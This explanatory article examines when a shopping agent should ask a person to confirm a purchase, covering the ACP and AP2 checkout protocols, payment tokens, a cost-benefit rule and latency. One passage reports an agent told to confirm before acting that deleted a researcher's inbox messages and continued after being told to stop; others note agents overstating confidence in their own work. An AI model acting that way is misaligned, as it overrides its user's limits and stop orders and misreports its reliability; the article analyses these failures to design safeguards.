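# Asking a person to confirm an AI agent's purchase before it executes: what the extra step costs and when it is worth it

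## How an agent's checkout is divided into a create step and a confirm step

A shopping agent is a program, built on a large language model, that finds goods for a person and can also buy them. The person says what they want in ordinary words. The agent searches shops, compares what it finds, fills a basket, and then exchanges data with the merchant's computers to get a price and delivery date and place the order. OpenAI, Meta and Google all run such services. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* reports that they launched within about a year of one another.

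A program that can spend someone's money can be designed to place an order as soon as it has chosen a product, or to prepare the order, show it to the person and commit no money until the person approves. Asking for approval catches some mistaken purchases, but it takes time and attention at every purchase, and some people never get round to approving a good order.

An agent's checkout involves four parties. The buyer pays for the goods. The agent, run by a company called the agent platform, acts for the buyer. The merchant, called the merchant of record in the trade, sets the price, holds the stock, ships the goods and accepts returns. The payment provider, such as Stripe or Adyen, moves the money from the buyer's card to the merchant. It must first ask the bank that issued the card for approval, over a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the bank can refuse.

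For example, a buyer might ask an agent for black running shoes in size 9, for no more than $100 including tax and delivery. The agent finds a pair for $88, and $7 in tax and $5 for delivery bring the total to exactly $100. The order meets the budget but could still be wrong, because the agent may have picked size 8, dark blue, or a shop that doesn't accept returns.

In the create step, the agent assembles this order and the merchant returns a priced checkout, but nothing has been bought yet. In the confirm step, the person approves that exact order. The agent then executes the purchase by placing the order and committing the payment. If the buyer did not want the shoes, or would not have approved them, this is a wrong execution.

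The two designs need a similar number of messages. A one-step purchase takes one round trip, which is a request ("buy these shoes") and its reply. Dividing the purchase into two steps adds a second round trip between the machines and another to the person, who may not reply right away if, for example, they are asleep.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol, call by call

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is an open standard for how agents and merchants exchange information, created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The merchant sets up a few web addresses, and the agent sends requests ("calls") to them. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* lists five calls, and the reply to each contains the full current state of the checkout, so the agent never has to piece the order together from separate replies.

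For the shoes, the calls run as follows.

| Call | What the agent sends | What comes back | Money committed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create | The product number, the quantity, the currency and usually an address | A session number, the price, tax, delivery options and total, links to the terms and the return policy, and a status | No |
| Retrieve | The session number | The same state again, refreshed | No |
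| Update | A change, such as faster delivery or another size | New totals | No |
| Complete | A payment token | An order number and the status "completed" | Yes |
| Cancel | The session number | The status "canceled"; the merchant releases any stock it had reserved | No |

The checkout session's status determines when the agent should ask the shopper to confirm. According to Adyen's *AI agent API integration with ACP*, which documents the calls for companies that build agents, the status is "not ready for payment" while something blocks the purchase, such as the shoes being out of stock or the merchant not delivering to that address. The status becomes "ready for payment" when the data are valid and the total is final. Adyen tells developers to prompt the shopper at that point and only then to call complete. It also tells them to show the shopper the merchant's totals rather than any the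 agent has calculated. If the price has changed by the time the agent calls complete, the merchant rejects the call, and the agent has to fetch the session again and ask the shopper to confirm the new total.

Between the last update and the complete call, one more request, which ACP calls delegate payment, goes to the payment provider instead of the merchant. The agent platform keeps the buyer's card details in a separate store called a token vault. The vault sends them to the payment provider and receives a token, a string of characters that stands in for the card. An allowance limits the token to a single payment, up to a maximum amount in one currency, to one merchant, for one checkout session, before an expiry time. For the shoes, the maximum is $100. Neither a misbehaving agent nor a thief could use the token at another shop.

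However, the allowance specifies the session and a maximum amount without listing the goods. If the agent orders size 9 instead of size 8 at the same price, the purchase still fits the allowance. The token therefore protects the buyer well against overcharging and theft, but hardly at all against mistakes that a person would spot by reading the order.

In Adyen's sequence, the shopper sends the agent two messages. The first ("Buy these headphones", in Adyen's example) triggers the create call, after which the agent displays an order summary. The second, "Pay now", is the confirm step and triggers delegate payment, then complete.

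OpenAI first used ACP in Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that let people in the United States buy without leaving the chat. Despite its label, the "Buy" button only opened the create step, and the shopper committed money later by approving the total. According to BGR's *You Can Now Shop On ChatGPT Using 'Instant Checkout'*, the shopper pressed "Buy" and gave payment and shipping details near the beginning, then saw the delivery options and the total, and could still back out. ChatGPT obtained the payment token and sent the order only after the shopper continued. OpenAI promised at the launch that users would explicitly confirm each step before any action, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*.

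The platform made that promise, and the merchant has to take it on trust. The complete call, as Adyen documents it, requires only the payment data. It can also include the buyer's contact details, a record of which advertiser or publisher sent the buyer, and the buyer's marketing choices, including consent to promotional emails. It has no field for consent to the purchase. On receiving the call, the merchant checks that it supports the payment method, charges the token through its payment provider, creates the order and returns the details.

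The merchant therefore has only indirect evidence that a person confirmed the purchase. The payment provider issued a token for this session, and it issues tokens only to platforms it has vetted (Adyen requires a security review and the card industry's top level of data-security compliance). The merchant can infer from the token that a reputable company is behind the request, but not that anyone said "Pay now", because a platform that skipped the question could send exactly the same message.

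### AP2 when the buyer is present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed records of what the buyer authorised, called mandates, to the checkout messages. It works alongside a separate commerce protocol, which still handles catalogues, baskets and changes of address. One such protocol is the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google uses for checkout in its Gemini assistant.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment side that the agent may pay for them. Either can be closed, covering one exact order, or open, setting limits within which the agent may act while the buyer is away. AP2's older *Life of a Transaction* uses "Cart Mandate" for a closed Checkout Mandate and "Intent Mandate" for the advance authorisation that open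 mandates now carry.

The specification also defines two more roles than ACP. It splits the payment provider into a credential provider, which holds the buyer's means of payment (a digital wallet, for example), and the merchant's payment processor. It also adds a fifth role, the trusted surface, which is the screen on which the buyer sees the order and signs it. The merchant and both payment roles may use language models to handle their messages, but the trusted surface and every check of a mandate must run on ordinary deterministic code. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker because an agent that controlled the approval screen could, for example, display size 9 and collect a signature for size 8.

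With the buyer at hand, the purchase of the shoes goes like this:

1. The agent assembles the order. The merchant returns the checkout (black, size 9, $100) as a file bearing the merchant's digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate for that file and passes both to the trusted surface.
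3. The trusted surface shows the buyer the order and the payment. The buyer approves, and the two mandates now carry a signature.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and releases a payment credential.
5. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and has its processor take the payment.
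6. The merchant and the processor each return a receipt.

The buyer's bank or any other party can also interrupt with its own challenge, such as 3D Secure, an extra check that card issuers run. The buyer has to answer the challenge on a trusted surface as well.

A hash does most of the work in step 5. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different fingerprint. The Checkout Mandate contains the hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If the agent swapped in size 8 after the buyer had approved size 9, the fingerprints would no longer match, and the merchant would have to refuse the order and return an error. ACP's token caps what the shoes may cost; an AP2 mandate fixes which shoes they are. The Payment Mandate contains the same hash, which ties the money to the same pair. (Someone holding only the hash might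 try to work out the basket by fingerprinting likely orders until one matched. To block this, the specification requires a type of signature with a random element in it.)

So a merchant under AP2 does have a signed record of a person's approval. How much the signature proves depends on whose key made it. The specification lets the merchant verify it against either a credential that belongs to the user or a list of agent providers that the merchant trusts. The signature can be traced to the buyer in the first case, but in the second it seems to be traced to a company that says it asked the buyer. The second case is closer to the position under ACP, though the company's assurance is now signed and attached to one particular order. AP2 also allows one firm to fill several or all of the five roles, so the firm that runs the agent may also run the screen that serves as a check on it.

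According to the AP2 specification, the mandates are often unnecessary when the buyer is present, because the buyer reviews the final order anyway and a conventional web checkout between the merchant and the trusted surface can often replace them. The mandates matter more in a later dispute, when they and the receipts show what the buyer authorised and what each party received, although AP2 doesn't specify how a bank would use them to settle a claim. A signed mandate for size 8 proves that the buyer approved that size, but cryptography can't prove that the buyer noticed it.

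### Confirmation by instruction and confirmation by enforcement

A user or developer can add a confirm step with much less work by writing "check with me before you pay" into the agent's instructions. The agent then checks most of the time.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gives a second-hand account of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Yan concludes that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that stepping in after the agent has begun may be too late.

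The anecdote is a single case and doesn't show how often agents ignore such instructions, but it does show why the instructions are a weak safeguard. The instruction was text in the model's input, one of many items that influenced what the model did next. The agent's access to the mailbox did not depend on that instruction or on her order to stop, which was also only text, so delete commands worked without her confirmation.

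An agent buying shoes can pay without asking if it has the buyer's card number, even if it has been told to ask first. If it has nothing to pay with until the buyer approves, it can't pay before then, however badly it misreads its instructions.

ChatGPT Wallet works on the second principle. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced it on 13 November 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners, as a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details and with a security check at every purchase. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token only after that approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and an ordinary checkout page accepts it. The wallet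 keeps a record of what the user approved. Because the token depends on the user's scan, persuading or confusing the model is not enough to obtain one.

The agent still has to use the token to complete the merchant's checkout. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* reports OpenAI's caution that an approved payment does not necessarily mean a placed order, so the user should look for the retailer's own confirmation.

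With ACP, whether code enforces the confirmation or the model is only instructed to get it depends on how the platform is built, and the merchant cannot tell which design is in use. In Adyen's diagram, the agent instructs the token vault to request a token after the shopper has typed "Pay now". If fixed code allows that step only after someone has pressed a button, the platform enforces the confirmation. If the language model instead judges from the conversation that the shopper has agreed, the confirmation is only an instruction to the model, and the only remaining protection is the token's limits on amount and merchant.

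To enforce confirmation outside payments, software must also recognise which actions require it. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the user's rules, which can allow an action, require asking first, or forbid it. The program reads each tool's name and description, has a language model sort the tool into categories such as spending or deleting, and asks the user when the sorting fails or is uncertain. On 100 tools it had not seen before, which Yan chose deliberately to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, it agreed with human judges about the main type of action 90 percent of the time. A confident mistake could still let a deletion through under a rule meant for something harmless. A payment protocol largely avoids this problem because the one call that commits money is known in advance, so a platform can require confirmation there.

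### How common agent purchases are

Very few purchases go through any of these steps yet. In late November 2026, etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026), citing a CNBC report, put agents' share of online transactions worldwide at 0.4 percent. Realtid attributes the figure to the consultancy Bain & Company. Neither outlet explains what Bain counted as an agent's transaction or over what period, and the figure depends heavily on that definition. Bain's own brief, *Agentic AI in retail*, says agents may "eventually" buy without human input. It describes consumers as mostly using AI to choose what to buy, and around 30 percent of US consumers say they use generative AI for comparisons and recommendations.

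Two forecasts from the research firm EMARKETER differ widely because they define agent purchases differently. *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects just under $50 billion of "AI-driven commerce" in the United States this year, roughly 3 percent of the country's online retail sales. EMARKETER's forecast for sales that an agent completes from end to end is $1.44 billion, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. That is a little under 0.1 percent of the online retail total implied by the first forecast. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a confirm step, but it deserves some caution because the series as Digiday prints it rises to $1.76 billion in 2028 and then to $2.17 trillion in 2030, which cannot be right. Bain's number is a share of transactions worldwide, so it need not match EMARKETER's share of American spending, but both are well under 1 percent.

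Part of the explanation is that the most prominent attempt failed within six months. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, for one item at a time, and said that more than a million merchants on the shop platform Shopify would follow. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that on 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind. OpenAI removed the feature the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. A spokesperson said that instant checkout was "transitioning to apps", according to The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT*, meaning that shoppers would finish paying in the retailer's own app or on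 its website.

Walmart's conversion rate (the share of shoppers who end up buying) was three times lower for purchases that shoppers could complete inside ChatGPT than for those where ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). This was not an experiment, and the two groups of shoppers may have wanted different things. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that fewer steps always mean more purchases. Axios noted in the same month that Gap was nonetheless just moving into in-chat checkout, while Shopify was letting millions of merchants sell through AI chats and keep the checkout on their own sites.

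By the autumn the effort had shifted to agents that use the merchant's existing checkout, an approach ChatGPT Wallet also takes. It was first offered only to adult subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States who hold an eligible American card. Such agents depend on merchants allowing them to shop. etailment reports that Walmart and Sephora allow them, while Amazon, eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block them, and Gap and the fashion brand Coach let them browse but not pay. Even an agent that is allowed to shop can fail to complete a purchase. Maia Bittner, a product chief at a financial technology company, had Meta's agent order windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone. About 17 hours later it told her that AutoZone had cancelled the order because of an unspecified error, and suggested that she buy them herself on Amazon.

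Buyers mostly want to be asked before an agent completes a purchase. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. In a survey by the identity-software company Okta, cited by Digiday, 31 percent of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete an unreviewed purchase, and 41 percent said they would not do so at all. The question was hypothetical, and most respondents had never had an agent buy them anything. Of the survey's early adopters, 62 percent said they would let an agent buy without their review.

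## When a confirmation is worth its cost

Whether the agent should ask for confirmation depends on the order, because a buyer who approves every order will spend time on many that were fine. The simplest test compares the loss (L) the buyer would bear from a wrong purchase, after any refund or return, with the confirmation cost (c). This cost is the monetary value of the buyer's attention and the delay each time the agent asks. If L is larger than c, the agent should ask.

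A confirmation is never worthwhile if the loss from a mistaken order, L, is no greater than the cost of confirming it, c. If a mistake would cost 30 cents and answering the agent costs 50, the buyer would do better to accept the mistake even if it were certain. L > c is enough to justify a confirmation only if the agent is always wrong and the buyer always notices. Otherwise, the buyer pays c on every order, but only some orders are wrong, and the buyer spots only some of those.

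### The full rule

Consider the $100 running shoes again, with illustrative numbers. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's proposed orders are wrong (the error rate, p) and the buyer, when asked, rejects 80 percent of the wrong ones (the catch rate, d). Reading the order and answering takes 30 seconds, so c is 50 cents if the buyer's time is worth $60 an hour. Asking also loses some good orders, because the buyer misses the message or puts it off until the shoes have sold out. Suppose this happens to 2 percent of good orders (the lost-purchase rate, f), and each would have been worth $10 to the buyer beyond its price (V), as the shoes would be to someone willing to pay $110 for them.

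Over 100 orders, answering the confirmation requests takes $50 worth of the buyer's attention. An average of 1.9 of the 95 good orders fall through, which costs another $19. The buyer stops four of the five wrong orders, so asking costs $69 to prevent four errors, or $17.25 each. Asking is worthwhile only if an average error would have cost more than that.

The general rule comes from comparing the expected value of one order under each design. If the agent buys without asking, the buyer can expect

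(1 − p)·V − p·L

and if the agent asks first,

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·V − p·(1 − d)·L − c.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·V − c. The agent should ask when this is positive:

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V**

The left side is the loss that the confirmation prevents on an average order. The right side is the attention it uses plus the good purchases it loses. (The derivation gives a rejected order a value of zero. A buyer who sends the agent back for the right size gains a bit more than that, so the rule slightly undervalues asking.)

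L is the buyer's loss from a wrong order, which can differ from the price of the shoes. If the shop takes returns, a wrong pair may cost the buyer $15 in postage and trouble. Although that is 30 times c, the agent should not ask for confirmation, because asking costs 69 cents per order and prevents an average loss of only 60 cents. If the sale is final and the buyer can resell the wrong pair for only $20, L is $80. The agent should then ask, because confirmation prevents an average loss of $3.20 per order for the same 69 cents.

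The break-even loss depends heavily on the error rate and the catch rate. The table uses the same values of c, f and V as before.

| Error rate (p) | Buyer catches 20% | Buyer catches 50% | Buyer catches 80% | Buyer catches all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $349.00 | $139.60 | $87.25 | $69.80 |
| 5% | $69.00 | $27.60 | $17.25 | $13.80 |
| 10% | $34.00 | $13.60 | $8.50 | $6.80 |

Halving either the agent's error rate or the share of errors the buyer catches roughly doubles the loss at which asking becomes worthwhile. If the agent's error rate fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would no longer need to ask about the final-sale shoes, because the $80 loss is below the new break-even of $87.25. A less attentive buyer also raises the break-even, which is worse because the agent makes as many errors as before and asking prevents too few of them to justify the interruption.

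If the buyer could approve in 10 seconds instead of 30, c would fall to 17 cents and the break-even to $8.92, so even the returnable pair would be worth confirming. This assumes that the buyer would catch as many errors in 10 seconds, which is doubtful if the time saved is reading time. Even if c were zero, the break-even would be $4.75, because asking also loses some good orders.

Treating the confirmation cost c as fixed is a simplification. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model separate costs for notifying a person, for the time spent answering and for each period a task stays unfinished. They prove that when several agents share one person, no ranking of their questions that considers each task in isolation is optimal, because every question delays the others. An order has one obvious moment for a check, just before payment. Longer tasks raise the problem of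 how to space several checks, which *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models.

### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

The rule so far compares only asking and buying, but an agent that doubts an order can also drop it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presents an older model that covers all three choices. Horvitz built it for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut waited, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

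Horvitz started with two options, acting (A) and not acting (¬A), and two cases, one where the user has the goal in question (G) and one where the user does not (¬G). Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, but dollars also work because changing the scale doesn't change the thresholds. In the shoe example, G means that the user wants this exact order.

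| | The buyer wants this order (G) | The buyer does not want it (¬G) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent buys (A) | u(A,G) = V = $10 | u(A,¬G) = −L |
| The agent does not buy (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = $0 | u(¬A,¬G) = $0 |

Write q for the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence. For the shoes, q is the probability that the order is right, or 1 − p. The expected utility of acting is

q·u(A,G) + (1 − q)·u(A,¬G)

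and the expected utility of not acting is

q·u(¬A,G) + (1 − q)·u(¬A,¬G).

On a graph with q along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. They cross at the threshold probability, where acting and not acting are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for q gives

q* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]).

An agent that cannot ask should buy the shoes only if the probability that the person wants them is above a threshold. With the values in the table, that threshold is L/(L + V), where L is the harm of an unwanted purchase and V is the benefit of a wanted one. It comes to 60 percent for the returnable shoes and 89 percent for the final-sale pair.

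Dialogue is a third option with its own utilities, u(D,G) if the user wants the action and u(D,¬G) if not. Horvitz observed that asking is typically better than acting when the action is unwanted and typically worse when it is wanted. The line for dialogue is then flatter than the line for acting and can lie above the other two lines in the middle of the graph. If it does, there are two thresholds instead of one, the first between doing nothing and asking and the second between asking and acting.

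The earlier numbers supply the missing utilities. Asking about a good order yields (1 − f)·V − c, or $9.30. Asking about a wrong one yields −(1 − d)·L − c, which is −$3.50 for the returnable shoes and −$16.50 for the final-sale pair. The thresholds follow:

| Probability that the order is right | Returnable shoes (L = $15) | Final-sale shoes (L = $80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the order | below 27.3% | below 64.0% |
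| Ask the buyer | 27.3% to 94.3% | 64.0% to 98.9% |
| Buy without asking | above 94.3% | above 98.9% |

The upper threshold restates the full rule. An order with a 95 percent chance of being right falls just above it for the returnable pair and well below it for the final-sale pair, so the agent should still buy the first without asking and ask before buying the second. The lower threshold is new, and it tells us when the agent should keep looking instead of asking the buyer, as it should when it is only 50 percent sure it has found the right final-sale shoes.

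Horvitz expected these utilities to change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or skip the calculation and set the two threshold probabilities directly.

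### Why an imperfect check helps only within a band

Horvitz's utilities for dialogue already account for the possibility that the user answers wrongly, while medicine treats the reliability of a check as a separate quantity. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for doctors who can test a patient before deciding on treatment. The doctor rules the disease out without a test if its probability is below the lower threshold, treats without a test if it is above the upper one, and tests in between. The calculation uses separate rates for missing the disease and for finding it in a healthy patient. A buyer's approval also has two error rates, one for letting a wrong order through (1 − d) and one for losing a good one (f).

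A test is a waste if its result cannot change the treatment. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the example of a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that the doctor would start treatment even after a negative result.

In the October 2026 preprint *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues derived what this principle implies as the stakes of an action rise. They study information that an agent has stored and may need to check again, such as a delivery address that a user gave it sixty days ago. The agent can act on the address, verify it first, or abstain. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, while the loss from acting on a false address is small if the parcel contains printed documents and large if it contains something valuable.

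Suppose a stored address has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the check is right 90 percent of the time. Of 100 such addresses, 90 are correct, and the check confirms 81 of them and wrongly rejects 9. Of the 10 wrong addresses, it rejects 9 and wrongly confirms 1. So a confirmed address has a 1 in 82 chance of being wrong, and a rejected one has a 1 in 2 chance.

The check can help only when shipping to a bad address costs between 2 and 82 times as much as abstaining, because outside that range its result doesn't change what the agent should do. Below 2 times, the agent should ship even if the check rejects the address, because the expected loss after a rejection is half the cost of a bad address, which is less than abstaining costs. Above 82 times, the agent should abstain even if the check confirms the address, because the expected loss after a confirmation is one eighty-second of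 the cost of a bad address, which is more than abstaining costs.

The cost of the check narrows the band. By the same formulas, a check that costs a tenth as much as abstaining is worth running only in the band from about 3 to 72 times, and one that costs more than 72 percent as much as abstaining is never worth running. For a perfect check, the band has no upper limit if the check costs less than 90 percent as much as abstaining.

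Wang and colleagues also built a program that applies this reasoning and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. When they changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the stored information the same, the program verified 0 percent of low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of medium-loss cases and 62.8 percent of high-loss cases. It carried out no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss carried them out in 64.2 percent. In the medium-loss cases, both versions carried out harmful actions 64.2 percent of the time. In the main test, a simple policy of running every available check still let harmful actions through in 23.7 percent of cases, partly because it didn't take into account whether the checks were good enough for the stakes. The researchers had deliberately corrupted much of the stored information,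 so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

A buyer's approval also has an upper limit, which the full rule misses because it compares asking only with buying. Asking must beat dropping the order as well, and that requires

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·V > p·(1 − d)·L + c.

With the shoe numbers, this holds as long as L is below $881, so one confirmation is worthwhile for losses between $17.25 and $881. There is an upper limit because the buyer's "yes" lowers the chance that the order is wrong from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent, and a 1.1 percent risk of losing $1,000 is too much for a purchase that brings $10 of benefit. A lower catch rate narrows the range at both ends. At 50 percent, it runs from $27.60 to about $352, and below roughly 7 percent, no size of loss justifies asking.

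When little is at stake, an agent may sensibly ignore an unreliable address check, but it has to obey a buyer who says no. Asking about trivial orders is therefore worse than useless, because a good order is lost if the buyer answers wrongly or forgets to answer. When the stakes are high and the agent abstains, the buyer can still place the order personally, or the agent can arrange a second, better check, such as having the buyer type in the shoe size before seeing what the agent chose.

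Buyers know best what they want, so on questions of taste their approval should be more reliable than a technical check such as an address database lookup. It may be less reliable on details, especially if the buyer reads only a summary the agent wrote. If the agent has misread the returns policy, its summary will repeat the mistake.

### The error rate of a single order

The largest practical difficulty is estimating p. An agent can state how confident it is in an order, but several studies suggest that these estimates are far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then review their own finished work. The agent based on Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77 percent of the time but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. The figures for GPT-5.2 Codex were 73 and 35 percent.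 Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five sets of tasks, including the simulated online shop WebShop, and found the same bias as in programming. GPT-5.1's average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

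Much smaller gaps between reported and correct confidence would also make the rule give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent reports 99 percent confidence in the final-sale shoes when it should report 95 percent. At p = 1 percent the break-even is $87.25, so the agent buys without asking and skips a confirmation worth $2.51 on average.

If an agent's confidence is too high by a steady amount, a platform can use past results to correct it. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2 Codex and removed nearly all of the average error. But the correction can't sort good work from bad. When they paired a success with a failure, the models' ordinary reviews gave the success the higher score only 51 to 58 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Matsnev's shopping agents did better on this measure, at 78 to 88 percent with one way of combining their step-by-step confidence. However, a score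 based only on the number of steps taken reached 74 to 84 percent, so much of the useful signal may have been that long searches tend to fail. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) likewise tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on how far along the task was.

However, some evidence suggests that an agent's own estimates can help it decide when to ask. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on whether their attempts eventually succeeded and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. Rough estimates may also be good enough when the agent weighs them against the stakes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a user might want, calculate how much an answer would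 improve the final choice, and ask only if the improvement exceeded the cost of the question. On tasks that included choosing flights and shopping from vague requests such as "buy a t-shirt", this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including rules that ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. Those questions were about what to look for, though, which is a different task for the person from approving a finished order.

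The rule also needs less precision than it seems to. Solving it for p gives the error rate at which asking starts to pay:

p* = (c + f·V) / (d·L + f·V)

The threshold is 1.1 percent for the final-sale shoes, so an agent whose error rate could be either 3 or 10 percent should ask either way. For the returnable pair the threshold is 5.7 percent. This is close enough to the assumed error rate of 5 percent that a small error in that estimate could change the decision, but the wrong decision costs little, since a needless confirmation wastes 9 cents on average. A platform with records of many orders could set p for a whole class of them, such as clothing from a shop the buyer hasn't used before, and get most decisions right without relying on the agent's own estimate for each order.

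### Unequal losses

Some errors cost the buyer much more than others, which a single figure for L doesn't show. Suppose that of every 20 wrong orders, 19 cost the buyer $5 each and one costs $500. The average is $29.75, which is above the break-even of $17.25, so under the rule the agent should ask for confirmation.

Now suppose the buyer still catches 16 of the 20 errors, but all 16 are cheap mistakes such as a wrong colour, and the $500 error is a subscription term the buyer never notices. The confirmations then prevent $80 of loss per 20 errors, or $4 per error. At an error rate of 5 percent, that is 20 cents per order against a cost of 69 cents, so confirmation is no longer worth its cost, even though the catch rate is still 80 percent. The rule should use the average loss from the errors the buyer would catch. Multiplying an average d by an average L gives the right answer only if people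 notice expensive errors as often as cheap ones.

The rule also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $2,000 as equal to a certain loss of $20. A buyer who couldn't pay the rent after losing $2,000 should therefore set L higher than the purchase price.

### Whose loss and whose cost

The calculations so far have used the buyer's L, c and V, but the agent platform usually decides when to ask, and it has its own values. Suppose it earns a $2 commission on each pair of shoes and pays nothing for the 30 seconds a confirmation takes the buyer. If a pair comes back, the platform returns the commission and spends $3 on customer support. It is then $3 worse off than if the buyer had rejected the order, so its L is $3. If the sale is final, it keeps the commission and loses nothing.

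With the same error, catch and lost-purchase rates, asking costs this platform about 4 cents per order in lost commissions. A confirmation prevents 12 cents of its losses on the returnable shoes and none on the final-sale pair. The platform therefore gains by asking only about the returnable shoes, even though the buyer would rather be spared that question and could lose $80 on the final-sale pair. The merchant has similar incentives, since it pays for shipping and handling on returns but doesn't have to take back a final sale. Disputed card payments and damage to a company's reputation are reasons to ask about the final-sale pair too, and either could outweigh these small sums.

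In their paper's ethics note, Wang and colleagues make the general point that the figures assigned to losses determine whose losses count. They recommend that anyone who sets these figures by hand document them and have them audited, because a mistake silently changes the threshold for acting.

A platform may also want approvals that catch no errors. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proves that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. A buyer who taps "yes" without reading tells the agent nothing about the shoes but does give it permission to buy them, and under AP2 the tap can leave a signed record. If that record helps the platform or the merchant refuse a refund, the confirmation lowers their L and raises the buyer's, and the buyer has also spent 50 cents' worth of attention.

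## The time added by waiting for a person

The buyer spends 30 seconds answering a confirmation request but may not see it for minutes or hours. This wait takes none of the buyer's attention, but the shop may raise the price or sell its last pair in the meantime, so the wait mostly affects the lost-purchase rate (f).

### Where the time goes

The messages between machines take the least time. Under ACP, a platform has to create a session and then complete it even if it never asks the buyer, so a confirm step adds at most one call, to refresh the order before the buyer sees it. An agent that clicks through a shop's ordinary web pages is slower. In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology allowed 20 seconds for each step of a shopping task, mostly for network traffic and screenshot analysis.

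The merchant's computers also have to check the order again before payment. Stripe's *Set up hooks* describes an optional approval request to the merchant, with a four-second limit for the reply. Most replies presumably come faster.

Bank authentication can take longer if it involves the buyer. Ravelin's *One fifth of payments sent to 3D Secure are lost* (2019) reports that authentication took 37 seconds on average, when buyers had to enter a password. Many payments now go through without any action from the buyer. Arcot (2026), which supplies these checks, reports that 58.5 percent of the 3D Secure payments it handled in February 2026 did so, while the bank challenged the buyer in 39.1 percent. The share approved without buyer action had risen over the year at Arcot, but Ravelin (2026) found it flat or falling in 28 of 37 countries. Both companies sell payment software and are reporting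 their own data.

Passkeys, which the buyer unlocks with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN, may shorten the challenge. The *FIDO Passkey Index* (2025) reports that sign-ins take an average of 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with older methods such as texted codes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys, collected these figures from companies including Amazon, Google and PayPal. They cover sign-ins, so a payment might take a little more or less time.

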